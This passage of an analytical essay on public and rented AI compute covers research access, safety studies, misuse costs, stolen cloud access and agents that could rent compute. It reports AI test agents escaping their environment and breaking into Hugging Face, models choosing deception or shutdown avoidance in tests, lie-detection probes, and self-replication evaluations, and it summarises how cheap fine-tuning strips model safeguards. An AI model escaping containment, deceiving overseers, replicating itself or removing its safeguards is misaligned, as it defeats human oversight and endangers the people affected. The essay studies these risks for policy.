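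Buying access to computing is faster than building a supercomputer. The NAIRR pilot began less than three months after the executive order because it used existing machines and donated services. India opened its portal about a year after approving the budget. The NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a supercomputing project led from Texas with total funding of about $457 million, received its award in July 2024, and Antypas expected it to start operating in the 2027 financial year, at least two years later. Isambard-AI took a little under two years from the choice of site to full operation.

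A machine that takes years to build also compares less well with newer ones by the time it opens, and public owners tend to keep old hardware. The list from Dahan and colleagues still includes 472 Nvidia V100s, a chip released in 2017. A government that rents can move to newer chips when its contract ends, though it then pays the market price.

Public ownership gives more control over who uses the machine and for what. The owner can reserve time for urgent work, teach courses on it or set up a secure area for confidential data. A company that donates computing has its own interests. For example, AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025) advertised up to $3.5 million in Microsoft cloud credits for work on drug discovery, new materials or chip design, so a linguist or a researcher studying model failures could not have used them. Projects also had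 to finish by mid-June 2026, less than nine months after they started.

Donors can also stop providing resources. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, three of the pilot's cloud partners, as "on pause". They gave no reason, and the pause may be temporary, but two of the three main hyperscalers were not offering cloud computing through the programme then. A paid contract would have protected researchers better. Credits can also lead a research group to rely on one company's software, which makes it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

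Public programmes that build their own machines still depend on suppliers, because nearly all the GPUs in these machines come from Nvidia. They risk paying Nvidia a high price for their next machine, rather than losing access to their current one because a cloud company stops supplying it.

Antypas called the public-private model "VERY advantageous" because it offers more kinds of resources than government could provide alone. The NSF was assessing its own programme, but the claim is plausible, since no public supercomputer could give researchers access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A mixed programme makes sense as long as the public part is large enough to keep projects going when a donor leaves. By March 2025, federal agencies were supporting 266 NAIRR projects and industry was supporting 172, with some projects counted in both.

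### What the compute achieves

There is little direct evidence on whether public compute leads to better research. The NSF publishes the number of projects, partners and states involved. These counts show that people want the resource and that it reaches beyond a few famous universities, but they don't measure what researchers would have achieved without it. Some would have used other machines or chosen smaller projects. Antypas acknowledged in 2025 that a full NAIRR would need both short-term and long-term assessments.

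The best recent evidence on compute and research output is indirect. Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 NLP conference papers. Where possible, they calculated each paper's hardware capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs used by the chip's rated speed, then compared it with the paper's citations. Papers in the top fifth by capacity were more likely to be among the most-cited tenth (14.5%, compared with 9.1% for the rest), though most were not.

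The main estimate, a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citation ranking for ten times the capacity, depends partly on how citations are measured. With a different database's ranking, the rise was 1.3 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.0, so the true association on that measure could be zero. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citation rankings.

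Chen and colleagues observed who had the hardware rather than assigning it at random, so their result does not show that giving a laboratory more GPUs would have little effect. Successful researchers may attract both better equipment and more citations, which would exaggerate the benefit of compute. Accounting for the past record of authors and institutions reduced the association slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7 points in the papers with enough data, but other differences between the groups could remain.

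Other features of the study could hide a benefit. It measures the size of the largest set of GPUs a paper reports, so four GPUs count the same whether the team used them for an hour or three months. The citation analysis covers only 2,194 papers from 2020–2023 that named both the type and number of their GPUs. Papers that relied on a company's model through an interface may report no hardware, although the model used a lot of it. A similar study of the NAIRR would miss projects that receive model access instead of GPUs.

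The sample also excludes projects that researchers abandoned for lack of compute, which are the ones a public programme is most meant to rescue. Participants in the workshop that Gil and Jha summarised said academics already choose questions to fit the hardware they can get. If so, a public programme could change which questions people study without raising the average number of citations per paper by much.

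The NSF could test this with its own records by comparing applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one, and following both groups for several years. The groups should be similar in ability and ambition, so a later difference in their work would be much better evidence of the compute's effect. Besides citations, the study could record whether applicants completed the project they had proposed, released a model or dataset that others used, or moved to a company to get the GPUs they needed.

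## Does wider access to compute make AI safer?

One argument for wider access is that outsiders could check the safety of leading AI systems instead of relying on the companies that build them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Marciniak says universities should be able to test such claims "without dependence on the firms being evaluated".

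The safety argument for wider access is that researchers need compute to reproduce results, test models, study how they work internally and develop safeguards. More compute outside AI companies should therefore lead to more safety research. Developers do some of this work themselves, but they have reasons not to publish findings that make their products look dangerous. Outside researchers should be freer to publish what they find.

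### What developers let outsiders see

A finding of dangerous behaviour can delay a product, embarrass its developer or help someone suing the company. Outsiders rarely see what a company decides not to publish, so the evidence that companies hold back bad news is mostly indirect.

A recent case shows how much control a developer can keep over outside scrutiny of its AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only outside investigation had a narrow remit. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report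 the incident, because the reporting duty covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents".

OpenAI did allow the investigation, though, and developers publish some unwelcome findings. Soni writes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September and promised more. But the developer chooses what to release. The three investigators needed OpenAI's permission to use the model, so more GPUs would not have helped them.

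### Two studies that relied on donated compute

Outside researchers have done useful safety work when someone gave them compute. One problem they have studied is that anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and a few hundred training steps are usually enough to undo its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on dangerous material. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). CoreWeave donated GPUs, and the team also used Isambard-AI.

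The researchers searched the training data for terms linked to biological threats and removed documents that contained at least two of them. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents to keep harmless biology in. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on general tests but had much less knowledge of the targeted biology. They resisted regaining it through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

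Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user put in its prompt. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents. The test measured background knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the unfiltered model from that project as a baseline to test whether training a model on many accounts of dangerous AI makes it behave dangerously. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned choice, which follows the developers' intentions, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

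The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on questions based on articles about AI safety. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered this rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9%, although these documents made up only about 1% of the data. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions that the documents did not cover. Much of the benefit remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the method lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

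Two-option questions are a crude test of behaviour, and the models were far less capable than frontier models. The team also lacked the compute to repeat its runs with different random starting points, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences might be.

Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours. That would cost about $90,000 at Nebius's on-demand price, and an academic with four H100s would need almost seven months. Isambard-AI has enough chips to supply 20,000 GPU-hours in less than four hours. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same size on about the same amount of text, so each model probably took a similar amount of compute.

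These studies support the claim that compute limits safety research, at least for questions about training. The researchers had to control each model's training data, so downloading a finished model would not have been enough. Both teams released their models and data, which other groups can study at much lower cost.

### Access to compute or access to models?

For many other questions, researchers are limited by access to models rather than compute. The strongest models are closed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. A researcher who rents a thousand GPUs still cannot run any of these models without the developer's permission.

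Structured access is one proposed solution. The developer keeps the model on its own machines but gives approved researchers more access than ordinary users get. With "black-box" access, researchers see only the model's answers. Deeper access may include the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) or permission to fine-tune it.

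Goyal and colleagues measured how much audits improve with deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large the probe was.

Deeper access barely helped measure how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. That difference is visible in the classifier's answers, so extra queries and a larger probe helped more. But deeper access was essential for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A probe that saw only the answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made.

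The other task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the scale used, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's internals averaged 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they averaged 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. These scores are for the type of lie the probes were trained on. On new types of lie, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data.

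The results of this study show that an auditor can't always make up for poor access with more queries. "Compute" here means the size of the probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters, so the results don't indicate how many GPUs an auditor needs.

An earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite points to the same conclusion. Teams had to find a model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

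Developers already offer researchers some access. *After the Award* (2026) lists programmes at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would see far more than anyone with a rented cluster, but their access would depend on the company's continued cooperation.

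Researchers can avoid this dependence by studying open-weight models. They can inspect every parameter without asking the developer, and the developer cannot edit their findings. But they need suitable hardware, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025). Running DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model from China, takes about eight H200s, which would cost about $256,000 to buy. Fully fine-tuning the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or at least 41 H100s.

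The table compares the cost of several research tasks at Nebius's on-demand prices for November 2026. It assumes that the customer rents whole nodes.

| Task | Hardware | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| Run DeepSeek v3 for a week | 8 H200s | $7,300 |
| Filter a training dataset, as O'Brien and colleagues did | 80 H100s for 1.5 days | $13,000 |
| Fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B for a week | 48 H100s | $36,000 |
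| Train one of Tice and colleagues' models | 20,000 H100-hours | $90,000 |
| Inspect the internals of a closed model | the developer's own | not for rent |

A small grant could cover a week of studying DeepSeek v3 on rented cloud hardware. Cheaper cloud compute therefore helps outside researchers study open-weight models, but it doesn't help them examine the internals of closed models, which only the developer can access.

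Open-weight models are imperfect substitutes for closed ones, partly because they are less capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that they lag the frontier by about four months, while O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months in 2025. A four-month lag matters little for research on how language models work in general, but it matters more for catching dangerous abilities early, because a closed model with such an ability may have been in public use for months before an open-weight model catches up. Open-weight models are even further behind companies' internal models.

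A finding about one model may also not hold for another. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, given only the text of the replies, scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Some developers release weights but withhold the training data or evaluation methods. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this "open-washing" and argues that it weakens scientific scrutiny. Researchers who want to know how training produced a behaviour may then have to train a model themselves, which again requires compute.

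### Would subsidised compute also speed up AI?

Public programmes support many kinds of AI research, including some that makes models more capable. A general subsidy could therefore bring forward the risks that safety researchers are trying to reduce. Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that legitimate safety research can itself advance capabilities.

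A subsidy shifts the balance towards safety only if its users devote a larger share of their compute to safety than the companies do. According to Soni, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The company counted work that served safety and capabilities equally as capability work, so the real share may be higher. If, hypothetically, 15% of the compute on a public cluster went to safety, the subsidy would raise the overall share of compute used for safety, but it would still add more compute to other work than to safety.

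Wider access probably has little direct effect on frontier AI, because the NAIRR's GPUs would need decades to complete one frontier training run. Academic research can still have a larger indirect effect despite its limited compute, because companies can adopt published ideas and use them on a much larger scale. This applies to better training methods as much as to new safeguards.

### Reserving compute for safety

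Funders could avoid part of this problem by setting compute aside for safety research and defensive work, such as making open-weight models harder to misuse. Gan lists several such proposals and pledges. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum compute shares for safety research. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not set a minimum share for safety research.

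These plans mostly concern compute inside the companies. Gan puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If between half and three-quarters of that went to research, 6% of the research spending would give safety about $170 million to $250 million. Renting as many H100s as the NAIRR has would cost about $13 million for the same three months at Nebius's price. Public compute therefore can't match the companies' safety research in volume. It is valuable because outsiders can choose their own questions and publish the answers.

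AISI comes closest to running a scheme that reserves compute for outsiders. Geodesic Research, the safety group that led *Alignment Pretraining*, thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) but does not say how much it received. Reserving a tenth of Isambard-AI would provide about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, enough for roughly 240 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues.

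Donated credits can also make research less independent, as Marciniak warns. Geodesic's project used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training documents and grade answers, so it still relied on two of the companies that outside researchers most need to scrutinise. A public reservation would reduce this dependence, though it can't replace access to closed models.

Anyone who reserves compute for safety research has to decide what qualifies, and applicants would have an incentive to relabel other work as safety research. Expert review of proposals, which the NAIRR already uses, could catch the obvious cases but could not settle whether a better way to make models follow instructions is a safety method, a commercial improvement or both.

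Gan's model gives some idea of when reserved compute would be most useful. In it, one company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% by taking compute from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early cuts it to about 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later risk. The 75% and the effect of safety research on risk are assumptions, so the model is not evidence that a reservation would work. The advice to start early is more useful than the percentages, and it would hold wherever safety methods take time to develop and danger grows with capability.

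### Would more developers mean more racing?

Cheaper compute could also allow more companies to build frontier models. In the Cambridge master's dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that the high cost of large data centres makes regulation easier because it leaves only a few frontier developers to watch. Having more developers could also increase the pressure on each to release models quickly and spend less time on safety. Gan cites several mathematical models of such races, but Gan's own model has only one company and represents its rivals by a deadline.

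Even without a race, more developers create more chances for an accident. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Suppose each AI developer independently has a 2% chance of causing an accident. The chance of at least one accident is then about 10% with five developers and 18% with ten. To bring it back to 10%, each of the ten would have to halve its own risk. The 2% is invented, and the total risk would rise more slowly if accidents had a shared cause. But the example shows that new developers must make the whole industry considerably more careful to offset the risk they add.

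Competition might make AI safer. Marciniak argues that concentrated power is most harmful when a service is important and hard to replace, and when nobody can see or review the provider's decisions. A government or business customer with several suppliers can drop one that has a poor safety record. Rivals also have the skills to test each other's public models and a commercial reason to publicise the faults they find. But they are no more able than universities to inspect each other's internal models.

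The evidence does not show which effect is larger. Kembery reasons from the cost of training, and Marciniak reviews ways concentration can cause harm, but neither measures how safety practices changed as the number of frontier developers rose or fell.

This uncertainty matters more for very large clusters than for academic compute. One of the EU's planned gigafactories, or a long contract for tens of thousands of chips, could support a new frontier developer, while a NAIRR allocation could not. Governments can therefore give many researchers enough compute to study models without adding another competitor at the frontier.

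However, small allocations will be enough to train more capable models over time. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. Renting compute for one of Tice and colleagues' small models costs $90,000. If that rate held, the same sum would, by late 2031, pay for a model as capable as one that costs $90 million to train today.

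## What harm could a customer do with rented compute?

A customer can do harm with very little compute by using or adapting a model that someone else trained. Training a new frontier model takes over a million times as much compute.

### How much compute different kinds of misuse need

A node of eight H100s running for a day is a convenient unit for comparing them. At 40% utilisation it provides:

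8 × 24 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This costs about $860 at Nebius's on-demand price. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 37,000 times as much compute.

| Job | FLOP | Node-days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model on one node for a day | under 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 1 | $860 |
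| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 | $400 |
| Train a specialised biological model | 10²³ | 370 | $320,000 |
| Train a general model at the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 37,000 | $32 million |
| Train a frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 million | $1.6 billion |

Fraud is among the cheapest harmful uses of rented compute. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. At 10% utilisation, a node running a model with 70 billion parameters could write about 490 million tokens a day, or roughly a million emails of 500 tokens each. The assumed utilisation is low because generating text usually keeps chips less busy than training does. The fraudster would still have to find a million addresses, get past spam filters and collect the money, so compute is unlikely to limit the fraud.

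A cyberattack may use more compute per victim, since an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) can try many approaches before one works. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes tests of more than 30 leading models. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one of its expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require over ten years of human experience. The report also estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. If that lag holds for cyber skills, a customer can now download a model about as good as the one AISI tested.

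Fine-tuning costs little more. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text. The longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, used 300 million tokens:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single node could do this in a little over an hour, for about $40. A model ten times larger would take about 11 hours. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far fewer steps than this. According to AISI, anyone who holds the weights can also switch off additional safeguards, such as a second model that monitors the answers. The developer cannot fix a copy that it no longer hosts.

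Cheap fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a dangerous model, though, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with filtered models that resisted it. A customer also needs suitable training data, which is easy to find for fraudulent emails but scarcer and sometimes secret for dangerous pathogens.

A specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which a user could easily repurpose to find new toxins. The now-revoked executive order behind the NAIRR pilot required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ FLOP. The threshold for general models was 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times higher. The table uses the lower figure as a rough size for a biological model that worried a government, but that figure doesn't mark the point at which such models become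 dangerous.

One node would take a year to provide 10²³ FLOP, and 46 nodes would take eight days. But data may matter more here than compute. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. A government laboratory with restricted data could therefore be better placed than a richer customer without such data.

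Training a general model at the EU threshold would take about 3,200 H100s running for three months. That is more than AWS's largest self-service reservation allows, and a frontier model needs 50 times as much compute. At this scale, governments worry most about other states and large companies, including Chinese firms that rent compute abroad, rather than individual criminals.

### What renting adds

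Judging the risk from rental means comparing what someone could do with rented compute to what the same person could do without it. Someone who wants to misuse AI could also buy a few chips, use a commercial model or steal another customer's access. The marginal risk of rental is the harm it makes possible beyond what these alternatives allow.

For small jobs, buying chips is a realistic alternative to renting them. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on two RTX 3090 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. The cards are slow, but a cautious criminal may well prefer them because there is no provider that could keep records or close an account.

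Rental makes more difference to a customer who needs many chips for a short time. Renting 46 nodes for eight days costs about $320,000, while buying them would cost roughly $13 million to $20 million at the Indian prices Mint reported. So rental probably adds most to the risk from specialised models, because a small organisation could afford the rent but not the hardware. But the customer would have to ask for 368 GPUs, a request large enough for the provider to notice.

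A commercial model is the easiest option. The user needs no GPUs or engineers, and the best hosted models are more capable than any available to download. But the developer can monitor requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

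Better safeguards on hosted models could lead some of these users to rent hardware instead. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort varied. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other. Goemans and colleagues point out that as open-weight models catch up, malicious users can switch to them and avoid the safeguards altogether.

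### Stolen access to hosted models

In most documented abuse of AI in the cloud, criminals break into a company's cloud account and use its access to hosted models, a practice known as "LLMjacking" after large language models (LLMs). This involves neither renting hardware nor training a model.

The security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024), attackers had stolen AWS credentials and tried to reach a Claude model, probably to sell access. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. By September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) had raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day. Attackers had also begun to switch on models that the victims had not been using. The attackers' customers included people whom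 AI companies had banned and organisations in sanctioned countries.

Microsoft sued one such group in December 2024. It alleged that the defendants had used stolen customer keys to access OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's cloud, and had sold others a way to make harmful images with those models.

The trade in stolen AI access has since grown. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026, with bills of up to $1 million. One resale service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250, so Google's analysts believe the service can profit only by using stolen keys. A supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly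 $1 million.

Rate limits can contain some of the damage. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed the traffic. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, said many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's own customers.

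### Abuse of rented hardware

Fewer documented cases involve attackers running their own AI on cloud hardware. In September 2026 Google reported that it suspected UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, of installing an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the group got free computing power and avoided some of the monitoring that a commercial AI service would have applied. That left only the victims' own security controls to detect the activity.

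In another case from the same Google report, an intruder behaved much like an ordinary customer. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes how the attacker found an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake and used it to enter the victim's Google Cloud account. The attacker then switched on a hosted model, applied for a larger quota of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and ran several large machines at the victim's expense. Blocking the hosted model alone would not have ended the abuse, because the attacker was also running these machines.

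In these hardware cases, intruders took over accounts that legitimate organisations had already opened, so checking customers' identities when they open an account would not have stopped them. None of the cases involved training a dangerous model.

The small number of hardware cases is weak evidence that such abuse is rare. A company that hosts a model can read suspicious requests and publish what it finds, while an IaaS provider doesn't normally see what its customers' software is doing. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a single node and pays the bill gives nobody an obvious reason to investigate. Stolen accounts are easier to detect because the victim receives the bill.

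ITmedia reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts on the underground forums Google monitors more than doubled in 2026. Buyers mainly wanted accounts for commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and for AI coding tools. This suggests that many criminals still prefer using a good hosted model to running their own.

### How much difference does compute make?

A sceptic can accept these cases and still doubt that cheaper rental would lead to much more harm. The fraudster in the earlier example could buy two gaming cards, and Jet Night's customers paid less per month than it costs to rent a node for two hours. If compute is already a small part of the cost of a crime, making it cheaper should change little.

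Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), however, quotes Google's analysts as saying that the cost of leading models and high-performance compute is one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. The thefts partly support this view, since people rarely go to such trouble to steal something they can easily afford. But theft also hides the user's identity and gets round bans, so the thefts don't prove that price is the obstacle. Google sells both cloud computing and security services, and it did not measure how many attackers would do more if compute were cheaper.

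The sceptical argument is strongest for biological weapons, where practical skill may matter more than information. A randomised laboratory trial published in 2026 tested whether AI models helped novices with biological work and found no significant improvement on its main outcome, which was chosen in advance. If a model doesn't help beginners in the laboratory, giving more people the compute to run it should add little danger.

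Other evidence is less reassuring. In an AISI experiment, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reports that novices with access to a model succeeded at some hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Motivation could partly explain this last result, since keener participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

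These findings are compatible. A model may help a beginner write a good plan that the beginner then fails to carry out. A result that isn't statistically significant may also mean that the trial was too small to detect a real effect.

Another limitation of the trial is that it used models from mid-2025. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to eight months, open-weight models of that standard should have appeared by early 2026, so the trial gives some evidence of what a customer could run on rented hardware at that time. By December 2026, the best open-weight models should be roughly as capable as closed models released between April and August 2026, which are about a year newer than those in the trial. Without a similar trial of newer models, the result is not proof that current ones are harmless.

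The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. Someone who already has laboratory skills might gain more from a specialised model than a novice gains from a chatbot, and is more likely to know what to train it on. Renting compute also saves this kind of customer the most money.

### How efficiency gains spread capabilities

The amount of compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express the relationship between money and a model's performance in two steps:

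performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

The function fₕ converts money into FLOP. At Nebius's on-demand price and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on an H100. The function fₐ converts FLOP into performance, and it improves with better training methods. If either function improves, a customer can get a better model for the same money.

This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets more performance for the same budget, so those with the largest budgets stay ahead even as smaller developers gain capabilities they previously lacked.

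Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, before these spread to others. This gives governments some time to prepare. The leading developers can test their models, warn others and use the models for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before criminals with weaker models exploit them. In biotechnology, however, attack may be so much easier than defence that having a better model does little to help defenders.

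The argument depends on the leaders still benefiting from better performance. If a better model makes no difference to a harmful task past a certain point, smaller developers eventually catch up. A fraudulent email, for example, only has to be convincing enough to work. The analysis also treats compute as the main determinant of performance, although data and skilled researchers matter too.

If two trends continue, the access effect would, in about eight years, let a small customer train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now, for the $860 that rents one node for a day. Kembery cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a language model every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 13 months. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI hardware has doubled about every two years. Together, the two trends would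 cut the cost of training an equally good model by a factor of about 3.8 each year. The uncertainty in the algorithm estimate alone widens the eight-year figure to a range of five and a half to 11 years.

Research published by 2024 found both trends, and they may not continue. Rental prices have also risen recently, so cloud customers haven't been getting the full benefit of better hardware.

The largest developers would also benefit. A year from now, a $1.6 billion training run would match one that costs about $6 billion today.

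Open-weight releases spread capabilities much faster than cheaper training does. Someone who wants last year's best capabilities doesn't have to wait eight years to train a model for $860, because another developer is likely to release an open-weight model with them within four to eight months. For most misuse, that lag therefore matters more than the cost of training, and it depends on what companies decide to publish.

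Models can also improve after release without more training. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes improving a cyber agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens to reach the same success rate on one set of cyber tasks. An attacker with such a scaffold could make nearly eight times as many attempts on the same rented node.

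Another method is to use more compute for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a four-billion-parameter model matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by generating many answers and combining them. Ansari suggests that heavy use of inference could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, not measured. But if models keep improving with extra inference, rented compute will become more useful to a malicious customer who already has a model's weights. Rules based on training compute would not cover this use.

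### AI agents as customers

An AI agent could rent compute itself, either on a person's instructions or, more speculatively, to run copies of itself beyond human control. AISI tests the skills needed for self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining model weights and compute, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. Some tasks involve passing identity checks at a financial service or buying compute from a cloud provider.

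The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two leading models had exceeded 60%. According to AISI, models were best at the early stages of obtaining compute and money, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

These tests are much easier than the real task. AISI uses simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible, and tests each skill separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI claims that a model which fails some of the tests probably couldn't replicate itself, but not that a model which passes them all could. The tests therefore become less reassuring as scores rise.

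As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. That finding is less reassuring now because models have improved, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can leave a test environment without permission. Those agents were not trying to replicate themselves.

An agent that copied itself would need a steady income or a stolen account to keep paying for each copy's compute. Running a model the size of DeepSeek v3 costs roughly $1,040 a day at Nebius's on-demand price, or from about $150 a day on preemptible chips.

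According to Help Net Security, in the second quarter of 2026 Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud and set up a group of AI agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker built the system and used it to steal thousands of credentials from other organisations. The agents scanned for weaknesses and solved technical problems without human help, but a person had chosen the goal and written the instructions.

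As of September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems from start to finish. That may have changed, since the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

A self-replicating agent would have trouble relying on stolen accounts. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the break-ins and revoked their keys. An agent would face the same problem, and keeping access was one of the hardest skills for models in AISI's tests. An agent that paid its bills would be harder to notice because it would look like an ordinary customer to the provider.

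## Does renting from the cloud spread power over AI or concentrate it?

Renting compute has allowed companies with almost no hardware of their own to build some of the world's best models. But besides misuse by malicious customers, wider access carries the risk that customers of every kind come to depend on the handful of cloud companies that own most of the chips. Several of those companies build competing models.

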